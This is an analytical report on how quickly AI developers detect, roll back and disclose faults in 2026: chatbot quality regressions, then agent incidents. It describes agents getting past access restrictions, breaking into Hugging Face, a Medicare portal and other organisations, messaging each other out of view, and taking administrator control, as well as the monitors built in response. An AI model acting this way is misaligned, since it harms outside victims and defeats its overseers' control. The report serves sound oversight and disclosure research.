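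The share of users exposed was far larger than the share of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user whose requests were routed independently would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others got none, which helps to explain why their reports contradicted each other.

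The third fault had been present for months without doing damage. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper error in a compiler, the program that translates their code for the hardware. Whether the error occurred depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail on one run and work on the next.

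### Degraded quality and harm

The 16% is a share of requests, not a rate of harm. A reader who finds a Thai word in an English answer loses a few seconds, and code with an obvious syntax error usually fails as soon as someone runs it. Real harm is more likely when a user relies on a wrong but plausible answer. Anthropic did not estimate how often that happened. Claude's ability to recover from mistakes hid the fault from the evaluations, but it also suggests that many affected requests still ended well.

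Engineers find outright failures much sooner than poor answers. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors. Anthropic's status notice, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), lists the problem as under investigation by 17:29. The company announced at 18:00 that it had put a fix in place, but at 18:15 it was still seeing errors on two models. The errors continued until 19:20, so repair took up nearly all of the two hours.

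### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Days | Results of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April | 34 | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
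| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | 15 | No fault found |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16–20 April | 4 | No loss of quality found |

With the first change, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for a shorter wait. It announced the change in the product, then reversed it when users said they would rather wait. Monitoring alone could not have settled whether to keep the change, because that depended on how much quality a shorter wait is worth.

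The second was a bug. Engineers intended the software to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so again at every later step. Claude Code then continued without a record of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

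The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. They withdrew the instruction in the 20 April release.

The changes also reached different groups of users at different times, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the reported symptoms varied widely. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Anyone who saw complaints stop and then resume that month could easily have concluded that the 10 April fix had failed. A separate control group for each change would have prevented that confusion. Anthropic now promises gradual rollouts and an observation period for any change that might make the model less capable.

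Anthropic promised in September 2025 to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on live systems. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the complaints. The new faults were in the Claude Code product, not the underlying service, so even good checks of the service alone would have missed them.

Anthropic does not report what share of users or requests each of the three changes affected, so outsiders can calculate how long each lasted but not how many exposures it caused. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problem, and says users meanwhile assumed it was their own fault. People who blame themselves are less likely to report a problem, so the company's silence may also have made the problem less visible.

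### Other cases since 2025

Detection is faster when the public can read the output. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update on 7 July 2025, at about 11 pm Pacific time, accidentally restored some old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI says in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it noticed problems in Grok's replies on the morning of 8 July. Even if it noticed them just before noon, the faulty version stayed live for about three more hours.

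A much milder fault lasted for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, without the sudden drop in an evaluation that usually reveals a bug. According to a summary by The Deep Feed (2026), GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and OpenAI later found that 66.7% of the goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used a "Nerdy" personality. That traffic produced them at about 78 times the rate of the rest. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but Gizmodo reports that it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model did the same. This behavior was mostly harmless, but a harmful one could pass to a successor in the same way, and rolling back the current version would not remove it from the successor.

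Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, ChatGPT's model for free users, on 29 October to make its replies shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point. OpenAI published these results on the day of the release. The company had missed the fault in April 2025, but this time it measured the drawbacks and released the model anyway. It gave no comparable figures for the reduction in flattery, so readers cannot judge whether that reduction was worth the drawbacks.

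### Company post-mortems as evidence

Companies choose which incidents to describe. Anthropic says it does not usually publish this much technical detail, and the main accounts here followed days or weeks of public complaint. The accounts leave out faults that nobody noticed and any that a company repaired quietly. Their windows are therefore not a fair sample, and a developer could learn little about its own next release from the average.

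The companies that published these accounts also have reputations and products to protect. OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o described the restored version as more balanced, without mentioning that it was sycophantic too. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" before OpenAI published its longer account. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, but outsiders cannot check this. It also reports that its newest model, Opus 4.7, found the Claude Code bug when asked to review the faulty code, whereas Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic sells code review, and this was one trial on a bug that engineers already knew about, with no count of false alarms.

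Admissions are more credible than reassurances, because a company gains little from a false admission. OpenAI, for example, had no obvious reason to falsely claim that it had overruled its testers. Dates and descriptions of the technical cause are also fairly reliable when many users saw the symptoms and could contradict a false timeline.

None of these accounts gives the number of people harmed or compares affected users with a control group. Anthropic could have made such a comparison for the routing fault, because some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers while others went to the right ones during the same hours. Comparing the share of thumbs-down ratings in the two groups would give a rough estimate of how many extra complaints the fault caused, without anyone reading a conversation. Because the routing was sticky, the comparison would have to treat each user as one observation,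 and it would be biased if the misrouted users differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic has published the share of misrouted requests but no such comparison.

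## Agent incidents found weeks later

The first people to use a new model are often the developer's own staff. OpenAI gave some of its employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods and monitored their sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and the monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could stop the problem early because few people had the model and their sessions were monitored. Other agent incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months, and most happened before any customer could use the model involved.

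### OpenAI's long-running model

Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and continued after a check blocked its first attempt. Each step may look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss their combined effect. OpenAI's new monitor examines the whole history of a task. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

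A cap on the number of tasks also limits risk less when tasks are long. A day of autonomous work is about 1,900 times as long as the median Claude Code turn, which lasts 45 seconds. If the chance of an unwanted action grows in proportion to working time, 1,000 day-long tasks carry as much risk as 1.9 million short ones. A cap on hours of work would account for task length.

OpenAI also built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. To test the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity, but it published no counts. The replays covered only known failures. The model also behaves differently between runs, so some replays may have contained nothing to catch.

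In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It does not say how many tasks the model performed in that time, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the harm rate. The observation also covers only sessions with the new safeguards. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its models had broken into another company's systems during tests run without its production safeguards.

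### A contribution that others had already used

One of the unwanted actions had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. Staff were testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public code contribution, and took about an hour to get past the restrictions on outside access.

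OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but several participants had already copied its method. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The method had passed from one developer's model to another's, and neither developer could withdraw it from the entries that used it.

This did no obvious damage, and the contest's records improved. If the model had published a customer's confidential design, the same copying would have caused a permanent loss. A company can prevent the misuse of a leaked password by replacing it, but only if it learns of the leak before someone uses the password.

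### Four incidents and their dates

The other incidents affected outsiders more directly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

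Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained access to three real organisations' systems. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, and neither knew that the test machines could reach the internet. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports similar break-ins during Irregular's tests of Google's Gemini.

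| Incident | Agent acted | Developer learned of it | Victim told | Made public | Days from action to discovery | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | At most 54 | At least 29 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, but it already knew of the break-in | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 | 0 |
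| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had not reached one of them | 30 July | 85–114 for the earliest | 3 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | Unknown | 18 September | About 60–90 | Unknown |

The Medicare dates up to 10 September are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages released on 23 November. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States when the agent got in. Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest incidents, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible intervals for those.

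Google confirmed the incident on a Friday, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. By then Google had known about it for about seven weeks. It told the Guardian, The Irish Times' source, that it had seen no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage. It also said it had made sure the three companies knew, but the reports give no date for this.

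### One alarm led to the other discoveries

The developers learned of all four incidents between 20 July and 12 August, although the agents had acted in four different months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic began to review its own tests two days later. After learning of the break-in, Irregular told Google about the Gemini incident. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a wider review that it started because of the break-in.

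The intervals in the table are therefore weak evidence of how good each company's monitoring was. Anthropic's earliest incidents stayed hidden longer than the Medicare access mainly because they happened earlier, and each company found its own incidents once it searched its records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders or had kept quiet, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

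The surfacing delay in Anthropic's case was close to zero because transcripts recorded each action as it happened, but nobody had looked for this problem in them. Once staff started looking, they stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. They reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in.

Reading a small random sample would probably have missed all six of these runs. A reviewer who read 1% of all the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of them, and would have had to read about 39%, or 55,000 runs, for a 95% chance. Staff found the incidents by searching specifically for evidence of internet access from machines that should have had none. That kind of search is fast, but someone has to think of what to look for first.

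### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had warnings more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, its agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared storage service, and late that month some of them got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed both problems at the time.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two more warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the storage service had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the access they had found and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

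In this case people had the evidence but did not act on it in time. The team that had seen the messages in May did not convey their significance to the leaders who handled the July failure. The alerts were also harder to interpret because a test that asks a model to break into computers will produce signs of hacking even when everything goes to plan. Each alert is therefore weak evidence of a real problem. In sequential-testing terms, the baseline alert rate was high. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

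Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself by cutting the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered its production systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI wrote to it as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The next day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events.

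Withdrawing the model then took longer than the table suggests. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July they found and stopped one more copy, which had been handling a little traffic. The rollback took nine days from the discovery, as long as the discovery had taken. Research groups may run many versions of a model at once, and a developer needs a complete list of them to be sure that it has withdrawn them all.

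The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the break-in. A review of that week cannot show how the company handled the warnings in May and June.

### Telling the victim

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government at least 29 days after finding the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had planned to finish investigating before sending a detailed report, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early results.

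OpenAI sent the message to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had used it. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

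Stopping the agent would still have left the weakness in the portal open to anyone else who found it during those 88 days, because only Services Australia could repair it. When an agent breaks into an outside system, the victim may remain exposed after the developer withdraws the agent, so the developer has to notify the victim as well as roll back.

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records or credentials. The agency had found none either when it told the minister, but it was still checking its logs. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent reached four government systems. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's activity on the other three was normal and involved only public information.

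Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed theirs either. A developer that waited for outsiders to complain would have missed these cases.

A public announcement may need to wait because an early account may be wrong or may draw attackers to a weakness that nobody has repaired. Even the security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without the agency's consent. The reasons for delay are much weaker for a private warning to the victim, because the developer can correct it later and it lets repairs begin. Anthropic sent its notices three days after it identified its incidents.

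Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. In early September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the posts similar to behaviour it had already described, and that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. Like the chatbot post-mortems, these accounts are not a fair sample of incidents.

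### Testing exposes outsiders

Most of these incidents arose in training or testing, as did most of OpenAI's incidents in general, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The incidents are evidence about detection delay and harm to outsiders, but they do not give a harm rate among users. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but in those runs Claude had instructions to attack a target and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have.

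After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, but customers may run far more than 100 times as many tasks as the testers did.

The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use. The agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, but it had been asked to look up medical spending, not to break into anything. Many customers give agents similar research tasks.

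Limiting the number of users would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the people harmed had never used the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that Claude had not been trying to attack, and the package took credentials from it. Customers had no access to the model throughout. A developer that starts counting exposures at the 1% stage of a rollout leaves out all the earlier runs in which the model could reach the outside world.

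Keeping a model from the public does not end exposure to agent incidents. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its Astra 6.1 model, partly because it did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks and permissions. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announces that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff did smaller tests.

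OpenAI's monitoring now covers more than the work of its own programmers. During training and evaluation, automated monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI is still extending the system, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model can use tools.

The company also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. Severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, before this rule existed, the investigators let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

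Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in if staff had acted on the first sign of trouble. Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and got the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers about three days later. But an hour can be too long once an attack has begun. The agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after they got that first data. Claude's malicious package was online for only about an hour before the registry hosting it removed it automatically.

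OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, so the monitor may do less well on a new kind of failure. A page is also useful only if people act on it, and the June alert had reached staff two weeks before the break-in.

Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". False alarms will be a serious problem at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a million, it will produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. Staff would need 500 hours to check them at 30 minutes each.

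Anthropic's changes are similar, but it gives fewer figures. It says that monitoring the tests in real time and checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and to examine outside testing companies more closely. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training.

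OpenAI also changed how it discloses incidents. On 16 September it published six cases of unexpected model behaviour, all from training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published one case 38 days after its discovery on 9 August, another 69 days after its discovery on 9 July, and others 114 days after their discovery on 25 May.

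Under the new process, OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve third parties. A break-in like the Medicare one would probably be one of these, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no fixed deadline. An analyst quoted by CBS News welcomed the process but noted that it is internal and voluntary.

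### Legal deadlines start at discovery

Laws that require incident reports set deadlines too, but these start when the developer learns of the incident. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems on the market at most 15 days after they learn of a serious incident, and less time for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer learns of an incident.

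These laws might not cover cases like the ones in the table. The EU deadline applies to systems already on the market, but most of the agents were still in training or testing. California's definition mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, although it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. The reports go to public authorities, and a report to California would not by itself warn an agency in Australia.

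Similar deadlines would have shortened only part of the delay in OpenAI's notice to Services Australia. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought the email forward by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI found the incident. A strict deadline that starts at discovery could also discourage developers from looking for incidents.

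A duty to search agents' records at fixed intervals could shorten the earlier period. If OpenAI had run its August search weekly from the start of June, and the search had worked as well each time, it would have found the Medicare access within about a week, with more than 80 of the portal's 88 days of exposure remaining.
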